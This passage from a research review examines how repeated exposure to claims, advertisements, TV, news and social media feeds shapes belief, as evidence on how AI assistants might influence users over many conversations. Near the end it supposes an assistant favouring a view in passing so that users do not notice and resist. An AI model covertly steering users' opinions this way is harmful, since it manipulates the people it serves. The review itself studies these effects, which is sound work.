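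Only about a third of the people who agreed to take part were included in the analysis, because many dropped out and some failed attention checks. This doesn't bias the comparison between facts, since every remaining participant saw facts at every level of repetition, but the curve describes people willing to read the same trivia hundreds of times in a row. The samples are also small. After a week, the effect of a single exposure was roughly twice as large as Henderson and colleagues found with ten times as many people, even though it was measured on a shorter scale. The tasks differed, but the contrast fits the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

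People also rarely read a fact 27 times in an hour. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel spread the repetitions over 15 days of everyday life. They texted people five trivia statements a day and asked them to rate how interesting each one was. On day 16, participants filled in a survey about whether the statements were true, and 435 of them gave usable answers. The researchers counted the survey as a viewing, so a statement with one view first appeared in the survey, and a statement with 16 views had also appeared in 15 texts.

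Truth ratings rose by about 0.25 points on a six-point scale each time the number of views doubled. (The paper's text describes this as the gain per unit of the natural logarithm, but the coding it reports gives each doubling a value of one.) This is the logarithmic curve from the previous section with β = 0.25. Fifteen text messages, which took a statement from new to 16 views, therefore raised its rating by about 1 point, close to the 0.93-point difference between true and false statements.

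The experiment also compared statements sent at regular intervals across the two weeks with statements sent on consecutive days just before the survey. Fazio and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two schedules. However, people had seen the consecutive-day statements more recently, which may have cancelled out a benefit of spacing. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* cites earlier research in which spaced repetitions had stronger effects. Any effect of spacing would matter for AI because people usually return to an assistant over days and weeks.

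### Why the curve bends

Fazio and colleagues tested whether a standard theory of memory could explain their results. They used MINERVA 2, a computer model from 1984 that represents each experience as a list of features. Whenever the simulated person reads a statement, the model stores a copy that keeps about 60 percent of the statement's features. When the statement comes up again, the model compares it with everything in memory, cubes each similarity score and adds up the results. The sum represents how familiar the statement feels. The more familiar it feels compared with the other statements in the survey, the truer the simulated person rates it.

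In this model, each stored copy adds about 0.22 (0.6³) to familiarity, so 15 readings produce about 15 times as much familiarity as one. The predicted ratings rise in a nearly straight line, unlike the actual ratings.

The model fitted much better once Fazio and colleagues assumed that people store a statement less faithfully the more familiar it already is, perhaps because they stop paying attention. Because of the cubing, a copy that keeps 30 percent of the features contributes only an eighth as much as one that keeps 60 percent. Fazio and colleagues note that other mechanisms could produce the same curve, so the better fit doesn't prove that inattention is the cause. The cause will matter for conversations with AI, where the wording and the arguments change.

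### A logarithm or a plateau

Both research teams found that a logarithm fitted their data better than a straight line. This shows that later repetitions add less than early ones, but not whether they ever stop adding. The table gives two curves fitted to the second experiment by Hassan and Barber, with the new facts left out. The logarithm rises by about 0.12 points each time the number of repetitions doubles. The other curve levels off at 4.79, the average of the last three measurements.

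| Earlier exposures | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rating | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 | not tested | not tested |
| Logarithm | 4.29 | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.87 | 5.10 | 5.30 |
| Plateau | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.79 | 4.79 | 4.79 | 4.79 |

Up to 27 exposures, both curves stay within about 0.1 points of every measurement, and averages from 57 people could easily be off by that much. After 300 exposures, the curves are half a point apart, nearly as much as the first exposure added. Hassan and Barber expect in theory that ratings will keep rising, but they observe that ratings seem to flatten after nine repetitions.

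With the new facts included, the results of this experiment lean towards the plateau. A single logarithmic curve fitted to all five averages misses three of them by nearly 0.2 points, although the plateau curve has an extra parameter, which helps it fit.

The text-message study has the same problem. Its logarithmic curve rises from about 3.8 for a new statement to 4.8 at 16 views, and would reach 5.9 at 300, which would mean that almost everyone considered the statement definitely true. But another curve, which starts at 3.9 and covers 14 percent of the remaining distance to 4.9 with each further view, stays within 0.1 points of the logarithmic one through 16 views. At 300 views it is at 4.9, a full point lower. Ratings could even fall after enough repetitions. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis of the mere exposure effect in which liking increased up to about 62 exposures and then declined.

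An average curve can also mislead about individuals. Suppose some people stop responding after two exposures, others after ten and others after fifty. Their average would keep rising slowly, much like a logarithm, even though each person's response reaches a plateau.

Separating these cases would require a reliable curve for each person, which takes many ratings. Zajdler and Schnuerch give the reliability of one person's illusory truth effect as γ²/(γ² + 2/L). The person rates L old statements and L new ones, and γ (gamma) is the size of the true differences between people relative to the noise in a single rating. If γ were one-third, eight statements of each kind would give a reliability of only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reaching 0.75 would take 54 of each.

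### From repeated sentences to repeated conversations

The effect in these curves doesn't seem to depend on exact wording, which matters for AI because an assistant rarely repeats a sentence word for word. In 16 of the results that Ye and colleagues collected, participants first read one version of a claim and later rated a paraphrase, which researchers call *gist* repetition. The average effect was 0.63, compared with 0.36 for the 350 results with identical wording. The difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues took other features of the studies into account, and 16 results are too few to conclude safely that paraphrasing works better. Still, familiarity with a claim's meaning appears to be enough to produce the effect.

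In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT reword posts from two real disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 American election was stolen and the other that elites had planned the COVID-19 pandemic. Their 1,200 American participants read sets of ten posts. Seven of the ten were copies of a campaign message for one group and AI paraphrases of it for another, while a control group read other material.

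Neither kind of repetition produced a significant overall increase in belief. On a six-point scale, AI paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.29. If repetition had raised belief in these claims as much as it did for the trivia in the text messages, seven earlier exposures would have added about 0.75 points. People who read the paraphrases thought that slightly more of the public agreed with the campaign than the control group did, but their estimates were not significantly higher than those of people who read the copies. An exploratory analysis suggested that paraphrases raised belief more among Republicans than among Democrats.

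The design may have hidden part of the effect. The illusory truth effect is easiest to detect when people rate familiar and unfamiliar statements side by side, which these participants didn't do. Many had probably met the claims during the preceding four years, so pretreatment is another plausible explanation. Most also thought the claims were false, with average ratings around 2.5 out of 6, and repetition works best on statements people have no strong view about.

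That last point limits how far the trivia results apply to politics. Bowes and Fazio (2026) note in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* that most research has used trivia and general knowledge. Researchers have also found the effect with opinions, rumours and product claims, but Ye and colleagues put its size at only 0.17 for news headlines, compared with 0.41 for ordinary statements. Henderson and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for beliefs people care about deeply. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar medicine or a foreign election may therefore be more easily swayed by repetition than someone who asks about abortion.

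The effect of repetition depends even more on whether people judge a claim's truth when they first see it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed people statements about invented brands. The 527 people who only read the statements later rated them as truer than new ones. When another 519 judged the truth of each statement as they first read it, the effect disappeared. Across the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed, the average effect fell to 0.10 when participants were asked to judge truth at first exposure. Arkes, Boehm and Xu's participants judged the truth of every statement in each session, which may also be why the effect grew so little after the second.

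The illusory truth effect could apply more to what an assistant mentions in passing than to what it argues for. A person arguing with a chatbot about immigration presumably weighs its claims, which should weaken the effect. Someone who asks for a summary or a travel plan may read the background facts without questioning them, much as participants in the experiments read trivia.

Judging a claim may protect a person from the effect of repetition only briefly. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the effect returned after a week, although participants had judged the statements at the start. Knowing the source may not help much either. In the experiment where people only read the statements, claims labelled as advertising gained about as much from repetition as claims labelled as scientific findings.

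The largest difference between these experiments and conversations with an assistant is that the assistant can add something new. The experiments deliberately hold the content constant, so they measure the effect of familiarity alone. In the persuasion experiments of 2025, presenting facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, and a second conversation can bring facts that the first one left out. If the effect of repeating trivia levels off because people stop paying attention to a sentence they recognise, then new wording and arguments should make it level off later. It would presumably still level off, because the supply of good arguments on any subject is limited. The levelling off after nine repetitions of one sentence is therefore poor evidence that the influence of repeated conversations levels off after nine.

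Conversation can also weaken belief in a claim, because a user can object and the assistant may concede the point or correct an earlier answer. Ye and colleagues examined 40 results in which participants learned at first exposure that a statement was false or doubtful, for instance through feedback or an unreliable source. On average, the effect of repetition reversed, to −0.18, and people rated those statements as less true than ones they had never seen. Knowing how many times an assistant has mentioned a claim is therefore not enough to predict even the direction of its influence, because some of those mentions may have been corrections.

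## Experiments that repeat persuasive messages and advertisements

People have little reason to resist trivia, such as an obscure fact about lithium. When a message argues for something, they may notice an attempt to persuade them, tire of the argument, or think of objections. Any of these reactions could strengthen with repetition, so the effect of a repeated argument may start to fall, whereas the effect of repeated trivia would only level off.

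*Again and again (and again)* (Koch, 2017) reviews studies of how repetition changes attitudes, which found widely different patterns. Attitudes kept improving mainly in studies of drawings and meaningless syllables, which don't argue for anything. In studies of persuasive messages, attitudes most often improved up to a certain number of exposures and then worsened. In other studies, further exposures had no effect or attitudes worsened from the start, and in a few, attitudes worsened and then recovered.

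### Familiarity and tedium

The standard explanation for a rise followed by a fall is *two-factor theory*, which the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1970. It holds that repetition makes people more comfortable with something as it becomes less strange, but also bores or irritates them. Attitudes improve until tedium begins to grow faster than familiarity, and then they worsen.

An invented formula shows how this works. Suppose familiarity follows a logarithmic curve, as belief in repeated trivia roughly does, while each exposure takes away half a point through tedium. After n exposures, the total effect is:

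A(n) = 3·log₂(1+n) − 0.5n

The total is 2.5 points after one exposure, 4.5 after three and 5.5 after seven, then falls back to 4.5 after fifteen. If each exposure caused half as much tedium, the peak would move from about the eighth exposure to about the sixteenth. So the theory doesn't predict a fixed number of useful repetitions. Berlyne expected the best number to depend on how complex the material is and where people encounter it.

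This flexibility is also a weakness, because a researcher who chooses the strengths of familiarity and tedium after seeing the results can explain growth, a plateau or a decline equally well. To test the theory, researchers have to measure boredom or objections directly. Koch adds that the theory ignores people's ability to recognise an attempt to persuade them. It also counts exposures without considering the time between them, although seeing a product five times in a minute is different from seeing it five times during a film.

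### Hearing the same argument up to five times

In *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, Cacioppo and Petty (1979) examined what people think when they hear an argument more than once. In the first experiment, participants heard a persuasive message one, three or five times in a row, then rated their agreement and wrote down the arguments they could remember. A control group didn't hear the message. The second experiment again compared one, three and five hearings, but participants also listed their thoughts about the message.

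Agreement rose and then fell with repetition in both experiments, whichever position the message supported. In the second experiment, it was highest after three hearings. Objections became less common and then more common again, while thoughts unrelated to the topic increased. People who remembered more of the arguments did not agree more, so learning the content can't explain the change. Cacioppo and Petty proposed that the first few repetitions give people time to appreciate the arguments, and that boredom or resentment later leads them to look for faults.

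The experiments don't show that the fourth conversation with an assistant would backfire. Participants heard an identical message several times in one sitting, which is probably much more tedious than hearing the same case once a week. The experiments also tested only three levels of repetition, so the peak could lie anywhere between one and five exposures.

Repetition can make people think more carefully about a message or less. In *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) set out to explain why some earlier experiments had found one effect and some the other. Psychologists measure careful thinking by comparing responses to strong and weak arguments, because a person who considers a message closely should find the strong ones much more convincing. They found that repetition widened this gap when the topic affected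 participants personally and narrowed it when it didn't. Repeating a weak argument may therefore work best on people who have no stake in the subject.

### When people notice the attempt to persuade

Koch and Zerback (2013) found that repeating a claim could both increase and decrease belief in it. As Hassan and Barber describe the experiment, participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit (very small loan) system. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition itself made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers more likely to see the claim as an attempt to persuade them. This provoked *reactance*, the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom to decide, which lowered their trust in the source and their belief in the claim.

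The two effects partly cancelled out, so a study that measured only average belief could have missed both. The evidence for the separate effects is weaker than the evidence for their combined effect, because Koch and Zerback randomly assigned the number of repetitions but not how suspicious each reader became. Readers who doubted the claim for other reasons may have been quicker to suspect its purpose.

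In another experiment, reported in *Wiederholung und Wahrheit* ("Repetition and Truth"), Koch and Zerback showed people election slogans and varied how often one of them appeared. Repetition made the slogan more credible, but only to people who already knew something about its topic. There were also signs that credibility rose and then fell as repetitions increased.

*Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which repetition made the source of the statements more credible, so repetition does not always lead to distrust. The contrast with the microcredit study may depend on how noticeable the repetition is, since few readers would miss the same sentence seven times in one article.

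Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, explain that warning people about a persuasive message can lead them to defend their existing view. But it can also lead them to move towards the expected message before they hear it, because then they needn't feel that someone else changed their minds.

Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, tracked people's reactions to campaign advertisements about distracted driving for nearly two weeks. They varied how many advertisements people saw each day. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think more about the content and resist it more, but did not make them more tired of such messages or change their attitudes. The researchers looked for straight-line, logarithmic and curved trends over time, but only anger changed, rising steadily with further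 exposures.

The study didn't find the steady fatigue that would support two-factor theory, though two weeks may have been too short. It could also have missed small trends, because its 1,416 observations include repeated answers from the same people. Participants did get angrier over time, but researchers who asked only about attitudes would have found no change.

### Why liking peaks near 62 exposures and brand attitudes near 10

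Two meta-analyses have estimated how many exposures it takes for attitudes to peak before they decline. Montoya and colleagues (2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles on the mere exposure effect and found that liking peaked at about 62 exposures, the figure Hassan and Barber cite. *Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015) combined advertising experiments and found that attitudes to a brand peaked at about ten exposures. People's memory of the advertisements rose linearly and showed no sign of levelling off before the eighth exposure, so an advertiser who tracked only memory would have had little warning of the peak in attitudes.

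The two peaks are so far apart partly because the studies measured different things. Mere exposure research typically asks how much people like a picture, shape or word that they have seen before, while advertising research asks about the brand being promoted. Unlike those pictures, shapes and words, an advertisement has a purpose that participants might resent, and it contains a joke, story or argument that can become stale.

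Which peak comes later also depends on whether a dose is measured in viewings or minutes. Ten viewings of a 30-second commercial take five minutes, whereas 62 two-second glimpses of a picture take about two. Measured in minutes, the commercial would reach its peak later than the picture.

The location of a peak can also depend on the formula used to fit the data. Montoya and colleagues described the average curve with a quadratic equation, which always has a peak or a trough. Suppose liking followed log₂(1+n), which never falls, and researchers measured it after 0, 3 and 15 exposures. A quadratic curve through the resulting values of 0, 2 and 4 would peak between the eleventh and twelfth exposures, although the true curve keeps rising. The decline in liking may be real, but a figure such as 62 is less certain than it looks. The shape of the curve also varied with the type of material, as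 liking rose and then fell for things people saw but not for things they heard.

Later advertising research has put the peak at a higher number of exposures. The trade publication WARC describes a study by Burton, Gollins and colleagues in which consumers tolerated more than ten exposures, whereas earlier work had recommended three to ten. Burton and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to seeing more media. If so, the peak depends on how much media the audience is used to as well as on the message.

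### Hundreds of political advertisements

Experiments outside the laboratory can expose people to many more messages. Critics have complained that earlier field experiments on political advertising used too few advertisements to be informative. One pollster compared them to testing how eating a single potato chip affects health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) answered this criticism in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by measuring the effect of a whole campaign.

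Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, spent $8.9 million on online advertising in the eight months before the 2020 presidential election. Its 536 different advertisements, which included videos and promoted news articles, criticised Donald Trump or supported Joe Biden. Acronym selected voters in five closely contested states whom statistical models rated as persuadable, and randomly withheld the campaign from some of them. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the voting records of 1,711,547 people in the treatment group with those of 287,735 in the control group.

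The average voter the campaign reached received 754 impressions, or about three a day. An impression means only that an advertisement was delivered to someone's screen. People clicked on about 1 percent of the promoted news advertisements on Facebook, and about half of the videos played for at least two seconds while mostly or partly visible. The average voter therefore probably paid attention to far fewer than 754 advertisements.

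| Voters | Effect on turnout (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the study | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Leaning towards Biden | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Leaning towards Trump | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The standard error measures uncertainty, and the margin of error extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. For the whole sample, the margin runs from −0.30 to 0.17 points, so the campaign changed overall turnout very little, if at all. The fall among voters leaning towards Trump is statistically indistinguishable from zero on its own. The 0.7-point difference between the two groups of leaners is only narrowly statistically significant (P = 0.036). The difference was larger in early voting, at 1.0 points, but Aggarwal and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

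These are intent-to-treat effects, because they include everyone the researchers assigned to the campaign. Facebook could match only about 60 percent of these people to an account. If the rest saw none of the advertisements, the effect on matched voters leaning towards Biden (the complier effect) was 0.4/0.6, or about 0.7 points.

If all 754 impressions had contributed equally to those 0.7 points, each would have added less than a thousandth of a percentage point. To detect an effect that small, an experiment on a single impression would need more participants than there are people alive. Finding no measurable effect from a single dose therefore doesn't rule out a small cumulative effect, although in this case even the cumulative effect was below one point.

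But the experiment compared the full campaign with none of it, so it can't show how the effect changed over time. Perhaps every advertisement contributed a little, or the first fifty produced the whole effect, or the effect peaked in the summer and then declined. Turnout is also a poor measure of persuasion, and the researchers couldn't observe whom people voted for. The voters were also seeing plenty of other political advertising, so pretreatment may have shrunk the effect.

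### Twenty-one months of radio advertising

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that let researchers at Pandora, an American online radio service, watch an effect develop. The experiment included almost 35 million listeners and ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned some of them to one of nine levels of advertising and kept them there throughout. These groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, and the number of advertisements per break was one, two, or alternated between the two. A large control group kept the usual schedule.

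Pandora couldn't always find an advertisement to play, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile apps, so the groups differed less than planned. The actual number of advertisements ranged from 2.7 an hour in the lowest group to 5.0 in the highest. The table gives each group's listening time in the final month as a percentage of the control group's, with the actual number of advertisements an hour in brackets.

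| Breaks per hour | 1 advertisement per break | Alternating 1 and 2 | 2 advertisements per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 101.8 (2.7) | 100.7 (3.2) | 99.8 (3.7) |
| 4 | 101.1 (3.1) | 99.8 (3.6) | 98.2 (4.3) |
| 6 | 99.9 (3.6) | 98.6 (4.3) | 97.1 (5.0) |

By the final month, each additional advertisement per hour had reduced listening by 2.1 percent, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points. The relationship was almost linear, so an extra advertisement reduced listening by about as much at the highest advertising levels tested as at the lowest.

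A 1 percent increase in advertising reduced listening time by about 0.02 percent at the start of the experiment and by 0.07 percent at the end. The reduction in the number of days on which people listened grew similarly, from 0.025 to 0.076 percent. The growth mostly stopped only after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues conclude that an experiment lasting a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three. Pandora's six-week phase-in of the changes doesn't explain the growth, because the calculation uses the advertising that listeners actually received.

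Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners needed time to notice a subtle change and that their listening habits adjusted gradually. The decay equation can produce a similar curve. If two-thirds of the accumulated reaction carried over from each month to the next, the effect would reach a third of its final size after one month and be almost complete after a year. But the average would also rise gradually if each listener put up with the advertisements for a while and then suddenly quit. About 40 percent of the lost listening time did come from people who had stopped using Pandora altogether by the final month. A further 42 percent came from people listening on fewer days, and only 18 percent from people listening for less time on the days they used it.

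*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment that changed the amount of advertising for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions stabilised in less than six months. A study can therefore be long enough for one outcome and too short for another, even with the same people and treatment.

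The Pandora studies show that people can take a year to respond fully to a small, constant change in a service they use often, and many people use AI assistants often. The studies measured how people reacted to being interrupted, not whether the advertisements changed their opinions, so they don't show that persuasion triples after the first month.

### Which features an AI conversation shares

Repeating identical content seems to make its effect level off early and then decline. Most experiments on repeated advertising use identical content, and Schumann and colleagues (1990) noted that researchers had rarely studied varied advertisements for the same product. An assistant's changing wording and arguments should delay boredom. But variety alone doesn't guarantee a large effect, since Acronym's campaign used 536 advertisements and didn't have one.

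A reversal is more likely when a message is obviously meant to persuade. The chatbots in most persuasion experiments argue openly for one side, so people who talked to them every day might respond much as readers did to the microcredit claim. Users have less reason to be on guard with an assistant that helps with recipes and spreadsheets. If it favoured a particular view in passing, it could go a long time without provoking reactance, at least until the user noticed the pattern.

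People usually ask an assistant about things that matter to them. The results of Claypool and colleagues suggest that, on such topics, repetition makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, which means personal relevance could either increase or reduce the assistant's influence.

A chatbot can also answer an objection, concede it or drop the subject, whereas the recordings in Cacioppo and Petty's experiments kept playing when participants thought of a counterargument. A good answer might prevent the late rise in counterarguments, but a string of rebuttals might make the chatbot's intent to persuade more obvious. Experiments with recorded messages or advertisements cannot show which is more likely.

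Finally, a laboratory participant has to sit through the fifth repetition, but a Pandora listener could turn off the radio, and a user can close an AI assistant or switch to a competitor. Those who stay for a year are likely to be the ones who found the assistant least irritating. A survey of long-term users would miss the people who had left, so researchers could wrongly conclude that there was no wear-out.

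## Studies of long exposure to news, television and social media feeds

Few experiments last as long as Pandora's 21 months, but people watch television and follow the news for decades. To study influence over such long periods, media researchers have mostly compared people who chose different amounts of exposure. More recently, they have run experiments that change people's exposure for weeks or months.

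### Heavy and light television viewers

In the 1970s, the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues began to study how years of watching television shape people's picture of the world. Other researchers at the time were testing whether a violent programme made people behave more violently soon afterwards. Gerbner was more interested in patterns repeated across thousands of programmes, such as frequent violent crime. Adult viewers have already seen these patterns so often that an experiment with one more programme would probably find little effect, a problem known as pretreatment.

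Gerbner called this slow shaping of beliefs *cultivation*. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, cultivation researchers look for the effects of heavy exposure to television's most stable and repetitive patterns, especially in drama. They can't measure lifetime viewing directly, so they ask people how much they watch and check whether heavy viewers' beliefs are closer to the world on television than light viewers' are.

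Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021), in *Television, Continuity, and Change*, combined 3,842 results from 406 samples collected over five decades. The average correlation was 0.107, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Someone who watches one standard deviation more television than average would hold beliefs about a tenth of a standard deviation closer to the world as television portrays it. Differences in viewing account for only about 1 percent of the differences in belief. The estimate has changed little since an earlier meta-analysis by Morgan and Shanahan, which found an average of 0.09.

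A correlation this small could arise without influence from television. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, television has no effect on fear of crime. Half the residents live in a safe district, where 20 percent are afraid and 30 percent watch a lot of television. The other half live in a dangerous district, where 40 percent are afraid and 70 percent watch a lot because they avoid going out. Within each district, heavy and light viewers are equally afraid. But across the town, 34 percent of heavy viewers are afraid, compared with 26 percent of light viewers, and the correlation between viewing and fear is 0.09.

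Researchers who knew which district people lived in could correct for it, but they can correct only for causes they have measured. The influence could also run the other way, if fear makes people stay at home and watch television. According to McGraw Hill's *Cultivation Analysis*, Gerbner and his colleagues replied by asking where the fear came from in the first place, since television had become the culture's main source of stories. That is a fair question, but the fear could also have come from direct experience, such as a burglary.

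Their other, stronger reply is that light viewers pick up television's stories second-hand from people who watch it, so comparing them with heavy viewers could understate the effect. Nobody can measure by how much without a group that television has never reached.

Hermann and colleagues found that beliefs were more closely related to total viewing than to viewing of particular genres. This counts against the simplest kind of selection, in which people who already think the world is violent choose crime dramas, because the relationship with genre should then have been stronger. But illness, unemployment or a dangerous street would also raise total viewing, and the relationship between beliefs and total viewing has weakened over the decades.

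Researchers can also survey the same people repeatedly. *New research confirms that partisan media consumption predicts subsequent shifts* (Dolan, 2022) describes a study in which partisan news consumption was followed by changes in people's attitudes, which suggests that self-selection doesn't fully explain the link between the two. This design accounts for the views people held at the start, but it can't rule out that a new job or a new group of friends changed both their politics and their viewing.

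### Fox News and its channel number

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used channel numbers to estimate how watching Fox News, a conservative American channel, affected voting. Viewers watch channels with lower numbers more, and Fox News's number had nothing to do with their politics. Many new channels launched in the mid-1990s, and cable companies often gave them the next free number, so Fox News might be channel 25 in one town and channel 65 in another. A channel position one standard deviation lower added about 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week. Among people who watched more for this reason, the extra 2.5 minutes raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points.

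The method would fail if cable companies had given Fox News lower numbers in conservative areas. Martin and Yurukoglu found no sign of this in how counties had voted in 1996, before the channel could have had much effect. They also found that satellite subscribers, who get the same channel numbers nationwide, didn't watch Fox News more in areas where its cable number was low. For MSNBC, which became a liberal channel around 2006, the same method gave an estimated effect of about zero, but the estimate was imprecise.

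An extra 2.5 minutes a week is a bigger dose than it appears. Channel numbers barely changed from year to year, so the extra viewing would add up to about 22 hours over ten years. The 2.5 minutes is also an average, so perhaps one person in 24 watched an extra hour a week and the rest watched no more than before. The estimate combines all of this exposure, so it doesn't show whether the early or recent hours mattered more.

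Martin and Yurukoglu also used a model to estimate that removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. They attribute the growth to a larger audience and an increasingly conservative slant rather than to accumulation. The later figures are much less certain than the 0.3-point estimate, because they require extrapolating from small differences in viewing to the absence of the whole channel.

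In the model, self-selection adds to the channel's influence. Viewers prefer news close to their own views, and watching the channel moves their views closer to it, so they watch more. Suppose a certain amount of viewing moves someone 1 point, and each point of movement leads to enough extra viewing to move them another 0.3 points. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 points. An experiment that fixed everyone's viewing time would measure only the first point.

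The model's predicted rise in polarization, the distance between the political views of different groups, was about as large as the rise national surveys recorded over a decade. Both rises were fairly small, and the predicted rise depended on viewers' preference for like-minded news.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Channel numbers change viewing only slightly. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) changed it much more by paying regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, whose coverage was far more critical of Donald Trump. Lempinen (2022) gives the main figures in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*. The 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox News a week. Broockman and Kalla randomly offered about 40 percent of them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings for almost four weeks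 in September 2020. This group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or roughly 22 hours in total.

Participants were paid only if they passed short quizzes about the programmes. They answered an average of 12.4 of the 15 questions correctly, according to *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Picot's interview with the two researchers. Three days after the payments ended, participants rated Trump about 3 points lower on a 100-point scale than the control group did. Their doubt that Fox News would report something bad about Trump was also 0.20 SD higher. Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how participants voted in the presidential election, and attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed.

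The largest changes were in what people knew and which issues they thought important. That month, CNN reported heavily on the pandemic while Fox News concentrated on racial protests, and each network left out much of the news that was awkward for its own side. Broockman and Kalla call this *partisan coverage filtering*. It can give viewers a one-sided view of events even if every report is accurate.

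Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox News and the changes in their opinions had faded. Because they were hearing the opposite message again, the fading isn't a clean measurement of decay. Broockman and Kalla argue that regular coverage "replenishes" partisan beliefs. In the decay model, a weekly viewer's opinions stay near a steady state, move away from it when the viewing changes, and return when the old viewing resumes. The result fits this model well, but testing it would require a third group who stopped watching CNN and didn't return to Fox News.

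### Changing social media feeds

Social media platforms use algorithms to choose which posts each person sees, so researchers can change what people see without asking them to do anything differently. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that rearranged the feed on X, formerly Twitter. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

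Participants whose extension moved the posts down saw 91 percent fewer of them than their control group. They ended the week feeling 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 4.1. Those who received extra posts saw 23 percent more than their control group and felt 2.5 points colder. If the effect were proportional to the number of posts, the warming should have been about four times as large as the cooling. The estimates are too imprecise to establish a curve, but they give reason not to assume that halving someone's exposure halves its effect. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so no one knows how long the changes lasted.

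Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested much longer exposure in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They gave 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit either their normal feeds or one of five altered ones. One altered feed moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down, and another added news from reliable outlets. The study lasted six months, but participants had used the altered feeds for only about three to four months when they answered the last survey.

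The altered feeds reduced polarization by 0.027 SD on average, including a 1.5-point drop in the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one. The two most effective feeds each reduced polarization by a little over 0.04 SD. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

The longer exposure therefore didn't produce a larger effect than the week on X. If the effect had grown by 2 points every week, it would have passed 25 points after three months. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Piccardi and colleagues recruited people with political feeds and told them to use X daily on a computer, while participants in the longer study could still see unaltered feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues think they measured a stable long-run effect, because users generally adjust to a change of algorithm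 within about three months. That estimate comes from industry experience with user behaviour, and opinions may adjust at a different pace. The last survey took place while the feeds were still altered, so the study didn't measure whether the effect faded afterwards.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that the algorithm's effect on political views seems to outlast exposure to it. In 2023, X let users choose between a feed selected by its algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for seven weeks. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. Among those who had previously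 used the algorithm, switching to the chronological feed changed these views by about 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility to the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Someone who follows an account continues to see its posts in the chronological feed. The researchers examined what the chronological feeds of newly switched users would contain and found 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of users who had never switched.

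This result is hard to explain if effects simply fade over time. If the algorithm's effect had a half-life of one week and nothing renewed it, less than 1 percent would remain after seven weeks, and people who switched the algorithm off should have moved back by about 0.12 SD. The study was large enough to rule out a reversal of that size. An effect can persist even if people forget each post quickly, because a choice they made under the algorithm's influence keeps supplying new posts.

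The evidence for persistence is indirect, however. Gauthier and colleagues compared different people, rather than switching the algorithm on for one group, switching it off again and surveying them later. People who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently to politics in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Their explanation would account for the results of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which found no effect on political attitudes from switching users to chronological feeds or showing them fewer posts from like-minded sources.

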